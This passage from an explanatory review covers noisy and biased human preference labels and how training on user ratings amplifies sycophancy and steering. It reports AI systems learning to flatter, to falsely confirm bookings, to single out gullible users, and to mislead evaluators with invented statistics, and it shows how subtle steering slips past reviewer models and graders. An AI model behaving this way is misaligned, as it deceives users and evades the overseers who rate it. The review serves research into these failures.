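If p is 80% and s is 20%, p′ is 68%. The gap in scores that fits these labels falls from ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39 to ln(0.68 / 0.32) = 0.75, but A still has the higher score. As long as s is below 50%, random reversals shrink the gap between two replies without changing which one scores higher. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that a reward model ranks replies badly.

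That calculation assumes unlimited data. In a real dataset, random errors also change some of the rankings. With 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa ranked a different reply higher in about 11% of the test pairs. Accuracy fell so little because the model went from right to wrong in roughly 6% of pairs and from wrong to right in about 5%. Some of these changes might have happened anyway, since two training runs on identical labels can also produce different rankings.

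Wu also reversed 30% of the labels selected by margin instead of at random. Reversing the pairs with the widest margins left the reward signal largely intact, while reversing those with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed it. For DeBERTa, the preferred reply changed in 23% of test pairs in the first case and 40% in the second. The second result is a concern because annotators are presumably least sure about close pairs, although an annotator who merely guessed would reverse only about half of those labels, whereas Wu reversed all of them. Guessing would give the reward model no information about those pairs, but it would not consistently train the model towards the opposite of what people prefer.

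Finally, Wu used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and graded the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. With no labels reversed, picking from 64 replies raised the grade by 0.335 compared with taking one at random. The gain shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. The grades show how far the damaged models departed from the undamaged one, but not whether people would have liked their picks less.

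Every damaged model still gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew. This is bound to happen, just as the highest of 64 dice rolls will usually beat the highest of two, so a developer can't treat rising scores as proof of better replies. Even the DeBERTa model trained with half its labels reversed tended to favour longer replies, so its scores were not purely random.

### How many labels are unstable?

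These experiments show what unstable labels would do, but not how common they are. The most direct way to find out is to ask the same people again, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test that did this. People compared pairs of replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, where one reply in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers.

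The ten annotators preferred the same reply both times in 68% of comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one reply much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few people, the true rates could be quite different. Someone who switched to "about the same" would also count as inconsistent.

An agreement rate of 68% does not mean that 32% of labels are wrong. Suppose each answer has a probability e of departing from the annotator's usual preference. Her two answers match if both depart from it or neither does, so

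(1 − e)² + e² = 0.68, which gives e = 0.20.

On this simple model, about one label in five is a departure. That figure is not comparable with the 16.3% that halved DeBERTa's margin, because Wu added those errors to a dataset in which, by Wu's estimate, 10–15% of labels were already wrong. Annotators who are inconsistent 20% of the time might therefore produce labels only slightly noisier than the ones Wu started with.

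People can be much more consistent about familiar things. In *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026), respondents compared places to publish research, and only 3.3% of their choices contradicted their own overall ranking. This figure somewhat overstates their consistency, because the researchers calculated each ranking from the same choices. An academic may have had opinions about journals for years, but an annotator has usually never seen either reply before.

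### Preferences made on the spot

Psychologists call a preference constructed when a person forms it on being asked, instead of retrieving it from memory. In the political scientist John Zaller's model of opinion, people hold many considerations about a subject, and their answer depends on which ones come to mind. An annotator might think mainly about accuracy on Monday and kindness on Tuesday, and sincerely choose a different reply each time. A non-attitude is an answer from somebody who has no opinion but wants to cooperate. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same policy question at different times were almost unrelated.

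Ghafouri and colleagues studied two datasets in which people gave ratings out of 100. People rated chatbot replies in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. The researchers compared the ratings that the same person gave for pairs of very similar prompts, and called them inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. They found inconsistent ratings for 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

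These percentages probably overstate the instability. In 70 of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs, the same prompt had received different replies, so different scores may have been reasonable. Only 44 pairs involved identical prompts and replies from the same model. One person rated a chatbot's ordinary response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

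The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These labels are interpretations, since nobody asked the annotators what they had been thinking. The researchers examined only inconsistent cases, so their counts can't be used to estimate how common either problem is.

For PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much her ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random groups of prompts:

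inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / expected variance in a random group of the same size.

A ratio close to 1 means that an annotator's ratings of privacy prompts are no more alike than her ratings of unrelated prompts. Annotators in the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than those in the less consistent half. The researchers then simulated a common procedure in which five annotators rate each prompt and the majority decides whether it is harmful. They report that leaving out the less consistent annotators flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. An appendix lists 17 flips when only the more consistent annotators voted and 11 when only the less consistent did, so the 18.6% may combine the two.

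This ratio does not measure whether people would repeat their answers. Self-harm prompts can range from requests for safety advice to requests for instructions, and an annotator who carefully distinguishes between them will have a higher ratio than one who rates them all at 95. The second will look both consistent and severe, which could explain part of the 13-point gap. The analysis is good evidence that verdicts depend on who the annotators are, but weaker evidence that the severe annotators' preferences are more genuine. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would improve a reward model.

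### A different question, a different winner

If people construct preferences as they answer, the wording of the question should affect their answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a game in which a vehicle gains points for reaching a goal and loses them for moving. Participants compared two routes. One group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", another which had "better immediate outcomes", and a third which reflected "better decision-making".

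Asking about immediate outcomes shifted choices slightly towards the route that had earned more points so far. Asking about decision-making had no reliable effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question designed to promote one criterion reliably promoted a different one. Each group had only nine or ten people, and routes in a game are much simpler than chatbot replies. The participants may also have had stable preferences and simply answered the question they were asked. Even then, a developer who treated "better" and "preferred" as the same thing would misread their choices.

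The format of the question can also matter. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had annotators score replies separately from 1 to 7 and compare them in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The scores and comparisons disagreed in 58% of 500 cases. Ties inflate this figure, because two replies with the same score counted as a disagreement if one won the comparison. But some disagreements had a recognisable cause, with annotators scoring the denser reply higher but choosing the more accurate one when they saw the two together. A thumbs button is like the separate scores in that it rates one reply at a time.

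The feedback format also affected which AI system looked better. Bansal and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to produce both kinds of feedback and trained a reward model on each. When people compared replies, the system trained on comparisons led the original model by 11.2 percentage points, and the system trained on scores led it by 5.3. When people scored the replies instead, the leads were 4 and 5 points respectively.

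### What averaging can remove

A developer may not need each annotator to be consistent. If annotators' errors are unrelated to one another (random noise), they tend to cancel out when many people judge the same pair, or when a reward model learns from thousands of similar pairs. But collecting more labels does not remove shared bias, which pushes most people's judgments in the same direction.

Suppose reply A is better than reply B. In the first case, annotators are careless, and each has a 70% chance of choosing A. In the second, B contains a convincing false claim, and each annotator has a 40% chance of choosing A. The table below shows how often a majority vote picks A in each case.

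| Number of annotators | Careless annotators | Annotators misled by the same claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 2% |

With noise, more annotators make the right answer almost certain. With shared bias, they make the wrong one almost certain.

PluriHarms contains examples of both patterns. Ghafouri and colleagues identified two prompts that ask, in different words, how to find weaknesses in an app. For 22% of annotators, the two ratings were more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3 because the differences went in both directions. For two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, a similar share of annotators (24%) gave ratings that far apart, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. If the two reactor prompts are equivalent, as the researchers judged, then the wording influenced people in a shared direction,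 and recruiting more annotators would only make the estimate of the 15-point gap more precise.

A result can therefore be highly repeatable and still be biased. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared ways of placing advertisements in chatbot replies. When the researchers repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated preferences from each, the reliability was about 0.97 out of 1. This is strong evidence that noise had largely averaged out, but it does little to rule out shared bias, which would be present in both halves.

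Even a slight preference can persist in a large dataset if annotators share it. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), participants chose between versions of a text with more or fewer of the words that AI models overuse, and they picked the version with more of them 52.4% of the time. A preference this small would be undetectable in a few dozen choices by one annotator, but it was clear across about 4,000 choices, and a reward model could learn it from such a dataset. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) gives a more serious example, in which factual errors and inconsistencies had only a small influence on annotators' overall scores.

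Unwanted persuasion can produce the same kind of bias. If a confident false claim convinces most annotators, they will probably choose it again three days later, and a new group will probably agree with them. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers secretly repeat at least 5% of each annotator's items, which would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. This is a cheap way to find someone who rates the same greeting at 10 and then 100, but annotators who fall for the same false claim both times would pass.

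## What does a model learn when it is trained on these ratings?

A reward model learns to favour a confident falsehood if annotators believe it every time, and to favour flattery if users give it a thumbs up. Training then amplifies these preferences, so a slight bias in the ratings can greatly change how often a chatbot flatters or steers people. Influence that raters don't notice is the most likely to grow.

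### From a small preference to a common answer

Training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. With no limit, this would push the model towards whatever text happened to score best, however strange. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. If training finds the best compromise between reward and penalty, the new probability of each answer is

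p(answer) ∝ p₀(answer) × exp(r / β).

Here p₀ is the answer's probability before training, r is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty, so a lower β lets the model move further from p₀. The symbol ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a model answers questions about rent control fairly 95% of the time, and in the other 5% steers people by citing only the studies on one side. The steering answers score one point higher. With β at 0.25, training multiplies their weight by exp(1 / 0.25), or about 54.6, and their share becomes

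(0.05 × 54.6) / (0.05 × 54.6 + 0.95) ≈ 74%.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a one-point advantage means people prefer the steering answer in 73% of comparisons. The table shows the steering answer's final share for that preference and for a much weaker one, starting from 5% in every case.

| People prefer the steering answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 6% | 7% | 11% | 28% |
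| 73% of the time | 13% | 28% | 74% | Over 99% |

The effect also depends on how common a kind of answer was before training. Reweighting cannot make an answer more common if the model never gives it, and the same reweighting that raised one kind of answer from 5% to 74% would raise one that started at 0.1% to only about 5%.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used the same formula, with β defined as the reciprocal, to find when training makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. On any prompt, agreement rises exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(r / β) than the correcting ones. Under gentle training, this amounts to comparing their average rewards. Under strong training, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can make agreement rise, even if agreeing answers earn lower rewards on average.

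They then checked how often real reward models have this bias. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer or ask "Are you sure?" after a reply. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them. The endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers produced more agreement with the mistake as the number of candidates grew, while on the rest it produced less. Because corrections scored higher on most prompts, a developer who looked only at the overall average could miss the large minority where endorsing the user's error scored higher.

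Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because a rater who holds the misconception in the prompt will prefer the reply that confirms it. They have not tested this. If they are right, thumbs ratings are especially prone to the bias, since the person rating the answer is almost always the person who asked the question.

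### Rewards for influence that people miss

So far, the example has assumed that raters simply like the steering answers. Some raters may notice the steering and mark it down. Let g be the extra rating that a steering answer earns from people who don't notice, c the rating it loses among people who do, and d the share who notice. Its average advantage is

(1 − d) × g − d × c,

which is positive whenever d is below g / (g + c).

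In the book experiment, about 22% of the people who used the persuasive assistant reported any bias. If the same share of raters noticed steering, the penalty c would have to be more than about 3.5 times the gain g for their ratings to discourage steering (0.78 / 0.22 ≈ 3.5). Among people who used the assistant that concealed its persuasion, about 15% reported bias, so the penalty would have to be nearly six times the gain.

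This calculation is an illustration, because nobody has measured g and c. The book buyers rated the persuasive and neutral assistants almost equally, so either the gains and losses cancelled out or both were small. Training on those ratings would leave the amount of steering roughly unchanged. In other studies, flattering answers did earn higher ratings, so by the same calculation, training on those ratings would increase flattery.

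The next table adds detection to the earlier example, assuming that g is 1, c is 2, β is 0.25 and the reward model learns the average rating.

| Raters who notice the steering | Average advantage | Steering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 74% |
| 10% | 0.70 | 46% |
| 22% | 0.34 | 17% |
| One third | 0 | 5% |
| Half | −0.50 | 0.7% |

Ratings deter steering when enough people notice it. But a model can usually steer in several ways, some easier to spot than others. Suppose it starts out steering crudely in 5% of its answers and subtly in another 5%, and that half of raters notice the crude kind but only a tenth notice the subtle kind. With the other numbers unchanged, training cuts crude steering to 0.4% and raises subtle steering to 48%. A developer who checked only for the crude kind would think training had solved the problem.

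This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Training favors answers that score well, and raters don't lower a score for anything they didn't notice.

### Models that singled out susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how far this process could go in a simulation. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training, on positive and negative feedback from users played by other language models. In each round, the latest version talked to the simulated users, and the researchers trained it again on the resulting ratings. There were four settings:

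- **Therapy.** Users described a harmful temptation, such as drug use, and rated the chatbot well if it encouraged them. It learned to do so.
- **Booking.** Users asked for a flight or another booking, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk them out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead.
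- **Politics.** Users asked loaded political questions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the view.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed them too.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, where many people would appreciate an uncomfortable truth, so they made only some of the users susceptible. The background notes for these users implied that they were gullible or depended too heavily on the chatbot, while the other notes described independent people. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour with them and to give everyone else proper advice. The result also held when other details distinguished the two groups, so the model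 did not need explicit cues about gullibility.

The reweighting formula applies to each prompt separately, and here the prompt included information about the user, so the fact that most users were not susceptible did not protect those who were. Suppose steering starts at 5% for everybody, gains a point from susceptible users and loses a point from the others, with β again at 0.25. Training raises it to 74% among the susceptible 2% and cuts it to 0.1% among the rest. Across all users, steering falls from 5% to 1.6%, so an audit of randomly chosen conversations would show a large improvement.

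Standard tests were equally uninformative about the real models. The therapy model for which 2% of training users were susceptible scored no worse on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training.

The researchers tried two safeguards, and both partly failed. One was to mix ordinary safety data into the training data, where it made up as much as three-quarters of the total in some runs. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the benchmark scores, which could have given a developer false confidence. The other was to have GPT-4o-mini review the conversations and remove those it judged harmful before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to cast doubt on the user's plans, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. Because the reviewer was good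 at spotting encouragement to take drugs but poor at spotting a discouraging hint, it removed the obvious behaviour from the data and left the subtle one, as the unequal detection rates did in the worked example.

Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be somewhat harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it. It can learn tricks that work on annotators in general but cannot adapt them to one person's weaknesses. However, annotators who write their own side of the conversation can reveal a good deal about themselves.

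### Models that convinced evaluators of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two models with about seven billion parameters each and asked real people to judge their answers before and after training. In one task, 35 experienced readers saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice and argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

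The reading task used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programming task, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests available, because they had found that people typically wrote two or three simple tests.

| | Reading, specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
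|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in evaluators' approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The answers hardly became more accurate. After training, the reading model supported its wrong choices with more convincing invented statistics and selective quotations, and it contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

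Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and disputed what the experiment shows about ordinary training, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Carroll had also co-led the study with simulated users, so at least one of the critics takes the general danger seriously. In the reading task, the software had cut the passages so short during training that in about 87% of cases they no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passage. The reading model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and its reward did not distinguish true arguments from merely plausible ones.

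When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49%, about the level of guessing (50%), to 72%. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not run the part with human evaluators. The original researchers told them that the information was limited on purpose, because real evaluators often lack the full facts. The published paper does not mention that the passages were cut.

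The re-examination does not overturn the finding that people approved more of the wrong answers after training. But the reading results came from an extreme case in which nobody in the training process could check the truth, so they don't show how large the effect would be in a well-run commercial system. That case may still resemble what happens on questions raters cannot check, such as whether a chatbot left out nine studies. When the truth was available and honest answers could score well, training made the model more accurate.

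### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a commercial product is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used to train it. According to OpenAI, the update made ChatGPT flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

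Thumbs ratings were one of several changes, including adjustments to memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish the weights of the signals or an experiment that isolated the thumbs data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

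Before the launch, the model generally did well on offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts. None of the tests that could have influenced the launch measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. The only warning came from staff who talk to each model before release. Some of them thought it felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem.

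OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the figures. It launched because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

User approval therefore failed twice, first as a training signal and then as a check on the result. The second failure was predictable from the first, because users in a trial will tend to approve of the kind of answer that earned high ratings during training, for the same reasons. The trial can show that training raised ratings, but not whether ratings were a good target.

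People did notice the flattery once the model was in general use, so sycophancy can become too obvious to miss. In the detection example, this corresponds to a rise in d. But the update changed the model abruptly and reached nearly everyone within two days. A milder shift, spread over several updates, would have given users less of a contrast to notice.

### What has changed since

OpenAI promised to treat sycophancy, deception and similar faults as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It had earlier said, in its first statement, that it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when using feedback. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction should help with harms that people discover later, such as a flight that was never booked, but it would help less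 with influence they never discover, because they may remain satisfied for years.

OpenAI addressed sycophancy more directly in its next major model. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used that score as a reward signal during training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers.

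These are large improvements, and the trials with users are more persuasive because they did not depend on prepared prompts. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, raises the concern that training against visible flattery may teach a model forms that people don't notice, though it accepts that reducing blatant sycophancy was a real short-term gain. The published figures can't settle this, because both measures count only the sycophancy that the grading can recognise and would fall even if subtler forms remained.

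In October 2025, OpenAI extended the approach to emotional distress, working with more than 170 mental health experts. According to the *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), it reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. The addendum lists emotional reliance, which satisfaction ratings can easily miss, among its new test sets.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router, a component that decides which of several models should answer a message. It trained the router continuously on how often people switched models and which responses they preferred, alongside measured correctness. User approval could therefore still affect which model a person talked to, even if it did not change any model's answers.

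Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether sycophancy has fallen across the industry. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May, reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought such guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. Without an earlier figure from the same classifier, these numbers don't show a trend, but they show that the average can be low even when rates are much higher on subjects where users have a lot at stake and there is no agreed right answer.

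Other reports cover many models at once. Gubailovsky's *AI Models No Longer Invent References, but Flatter More and More* (2026), an article for the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study of weaknesses that researchers had found in language models. The study found that nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and that the newest models almost never cited papers that did not exist. Three weaknesses had grown, including the tendency to agree with users. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) covers work from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which repeated pushing got chatbots to accept obvious falsehoods, such as that the earth is flat. But it also reports the university's statement that companies have since made substantial changes.

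The contrast between invented references and agreement fits the detection argument. Anyone can look up an invented reference and find that it doesn't exist, so complaints, automated checks and ratings all discourage the error. A user who receives unwarranted agreement has no similar way to check it. Developers may also have worked harder on references, which could explain the contrast too.

### Do simulated users exaggerate the problem?

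Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward harmful answers, and training produced some, as expected. The experiment shows how such feedback affects a model, but not how often real people give it. The researchers concede that parts of the experiment were unrealistic, especially the advice setting, where simulated users who took the harmful step then had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly. They did not test real users because repeatedly deploying such models would have been expensive and ethically difficult.

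The main defence of the simulation is its finding that a model can learn to identify and exploit susceptible users even when they make up only 2% of the total. If so, critics can't dismiss the danger by pointing out that most people would object. This is a good argument that training on ratings pushes a model towards manipulation, but it doesn't address how much data the model would need. The simulation could generate as many rated conversations with susceptible users as training required, while real users seldom rate anything. If the susceptible 2% each rate one reply in a thousand, a model may have too little data to learn to treat them differently, although a company with hundreds of millions of users would have more than most.

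The booking setting is harder to dismiss because it does not rely on gullible people. Nobody can see an error message that the software hides, so even a sensible traveller would give a thumbs up to a false confirmation and discover the problem only at the airport. Real people have also given milder versions of the feedback simulated in the therapy and politics settings. Claude users gave more thumbs up to conversations with a higher risk of distorting their beliefs, and volunteers rated flattering advice about their own conflicts above frank advice. The simulation probably exaggerates how extreme the resulting behaviour would be, but real ratings can favour the same kinds of behaviour.

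### Can other training signals cancel it out?

Commercial models learn from many signals besides user approval, and the GPT-4o episode is evidence that the others matter. OpenAI's main training signal had limited sycophancy until the company gave that signal less weight, and the later sycophancy grade apparently reduced sycophancy a great deal. A model trained only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is therefore a poor proxy for ChatGPT or Claude.

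Whether the other signals are enough depends on their weight and on what they can detect. Suppose a careful grader takes half a point off each flattering answer, while thumbs ratings add one point. If the grader has a weight of w and the thumbs have the rest, the net advantage of flattery is

(1 − w) × 1 − w × 0.5 = 1 − 1.5w.

Flattering answers earn a higher reward whenever the grader's weight, w, is below two-thirds. With β at 0.25, training cuts flattering answers from 5% to 1.3% if the grader's weight is 90%, but raises them to 7.3% if it is 60%. These weights are invented, but they show how a change in the mix can make training increase flattery instead of reducing it. OpenAI believes something similar happened in April 2025.

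If the grader can't recognise the flattery, it deducts nothing. Nothing then offsets the thumbs ratings, so the share again rises to 7.3%, even with 90% of the weight on the grader and only 10% on the ratings. A second signal offsets the bias in user ratings only to the extent that it detects what users miss. Rewards for working code or correct mathematics do this well in their own subjects, but they are little help in judging whether an answer on rent control presented the evidence fairly.

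Shapira and colleagues worked out a correction that would stop training from making the problem worse. The developer subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. The penalty is just large enough that the model agrees only as often as it did before training. In the two-answer example, it would equal the one-point advantage. The researchers proved that this correction changes the rest of what the model learns as little as possible, but they have not yet tested it in training.

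To apply the penalty, a developer has to know which users hold false beliefs and which answers endorse them. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model can convey agreement through selective framing, which is hard to tell from neutrality, and that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Their correction also only prevents training from making the model endorse false beliefs more often, so a model that did so in 5% of its answers before training would still do so afterwards.

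## How can influence be measured without relying on users to notice it?

To build a training signal that detects influence users don't notice, a developer needs independent evidence of how a chatbot affects people. Researchers have several ways to get this evidence, which differ greatly in the resources they require and the effects they miss.

### Comparing groups before and after

The most direct method is to run a randomised experiment and record people's opinions before and after it. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, did this for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated a policy, a pair of investment funds or a pair of food supplements from 0 to 100. Some then talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one option, while others read arguments for one option on cards. Afterwards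 everyone rated again and had a chance to act on their opinion, for example by donating part of their bonus.

The model outperformed the cards most clearly in finance and least in health. In health, when it was given a goal but not told to manipulate, it strengthened people's views less often than the cards did. Because the cards were also one-sided, these results measure only the model's advantage over one-sided reading, not its total influence. The results also varied by country, with participants in India often responding differently from those in Britain and the United States.

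An average can also hide influence. A flattering chatbot might make supporters of rent control more supportive and opponents more hostile, leaving the average unchanged. Researchers can detect this by measuring how far each person moved in the direction they already leaned. A chatbot that affects only a few people is harder to detect. If it moved 2% of users by one standard deviation and nobody else, the average would shift by only 0.02 standard deviations.

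### How many people a study needs

Suppose a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power), using the usual 5% standard for ruling out chance. If the effect is d standard deviations, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% power. An effect of 0.36, like that of the single open conversation about basic income, requires 121 people per group. An effect of 0.034, like that of eight weeks of covert argument, requires about 13,600.

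Measuring the same opinion beforehand reduces these numbers, because the earlier answers account for much of the variation between people. If the earlier and later answers correlate at ρ, researchers can multiply n by (1 − ρ²). EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Design* notes that earlier measures of an outcome are often very predictive.

| Effect (standard deviations) | No earlier measurement | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.9 |
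|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 121 | 91 | 44 | 23 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 1,178 | 565 | 298 |
| 0.034 | 13,600 | 10,200 | 4,900 | 2,600 |
| 0.02 | 39,300 | 29,400 | 14,100 | 7,500 |

*The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (2017) recommends combining earlier surveys with other techniques, such as averaging several questions into one index. Velez and colleagues did both. With their 2,566 respondents, a simple comparison would have had a typical error of about 0.040 standard deviations. Their actual error was 0.018, which a simple comparison would have needed nearly five times as many people to match. This corresponds to a ρ of about 0.9. Even so, by the formula's standard, the study had slightly less than an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.034.

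An effect that small can't be detected in any one person. By the approximation used earlier for ratings, a randomly chosen user whom the chatbot had covertly targeted would have about a 51% chance of being closer to the chatbot's position than a randomly chosen user of the ordinary version. Velez and colleagues estimated a shift of one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about monthly payments of $1,500, though the true figure could be zero. But among 100 million users, a one-point shift would be a net change of a million answers.

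A company with that many users could easily find the 5,200 volunteers that the table implies for ρ = 0.9. Outsiders have a harder time recruiting volunteers; Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters to enrol 4,423.

### Following people for weeks

A panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, can show whether influence builds up or fades when a control group keeps an unmodified system. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues instructed the chatbot to argue to some users that social media benefits mental health and to give others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, the difference between the groups was 0.03 and could have been due to chance. Researchers who surveyed people only once could have found a clear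 effect or none, depending on the week.

Panels can also reveal a gap between how a conversation feels and how it affects people over time. In the month-long experiment reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI that sought a relationship with users lifted their mood after each conversation by 2.5 percentage points more than an AI that avoided one. The lift shrank over the month, and the researchers found no lasting benefit to wellbeing.

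The choice of control group determines what a panel measures. *Tailored to you* (2026) compared personalised models with a non-personalised one over five days, which isolates the effect of personalisation. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) had some of its 625 participants stop using AI assistants, which measures the effect of having an assistant but cannot show which feature caused it. If the control group uses an older version with the same bias as the new one, the study will not detect that bias.

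Panels are slow and fairly expensive. Velez and colleagues paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, $2 per weekly survey and $10 for the final one. About 81% of each group answered the final survey. Uneven dropout might have made the groups no longer comparable. The team cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the first effect was so small, and nobody knows how long that effect lasted.

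### Asking people to imagine, or to decide again

Counterfactual questions, which ask users what they would think without the chatbot, cost almost nothing. They are useful when everybody has already used the system and there is no control group. Graham and Coppock found that people's guesses can be very inaccurate, so a cautious developer would first ask the questions in a randomised study to learn how wrong the answers tend to be on that subject.

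Asking people again after a debriefing shows whether they stand by a choice, but they must be able to reverse it for a suitable sum. In a pilot, Salvi and colleagues offered $2 for the book and almost everyone took the cash, so they lowered the offer to $1. Whoever runs the debriefing must also know what to disclose. Salvi and colleagues knew which books were sponsored, but a developer may not know about a bias that its model picked up during training.

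Even after a full debriefing, someone who keeps an opinion may endorse it, or may be unable to give it up, as the essay writers seemed to be.

### Ratings after the outcome is known

A shopper who rates a chatbot's advice before her television arrives is partly rating her own forecast. Suppose a television that meets her needs is worth 1 to her, one that doesn't is worth −1, and she thinks there is a probability q that it does. She then expects a value of

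V = q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1.

A false claim that raises q from 0.5 to 0.95 raises V from 0 to 0.9, so training on her immediate rating rewards the claim even though she will get −1.

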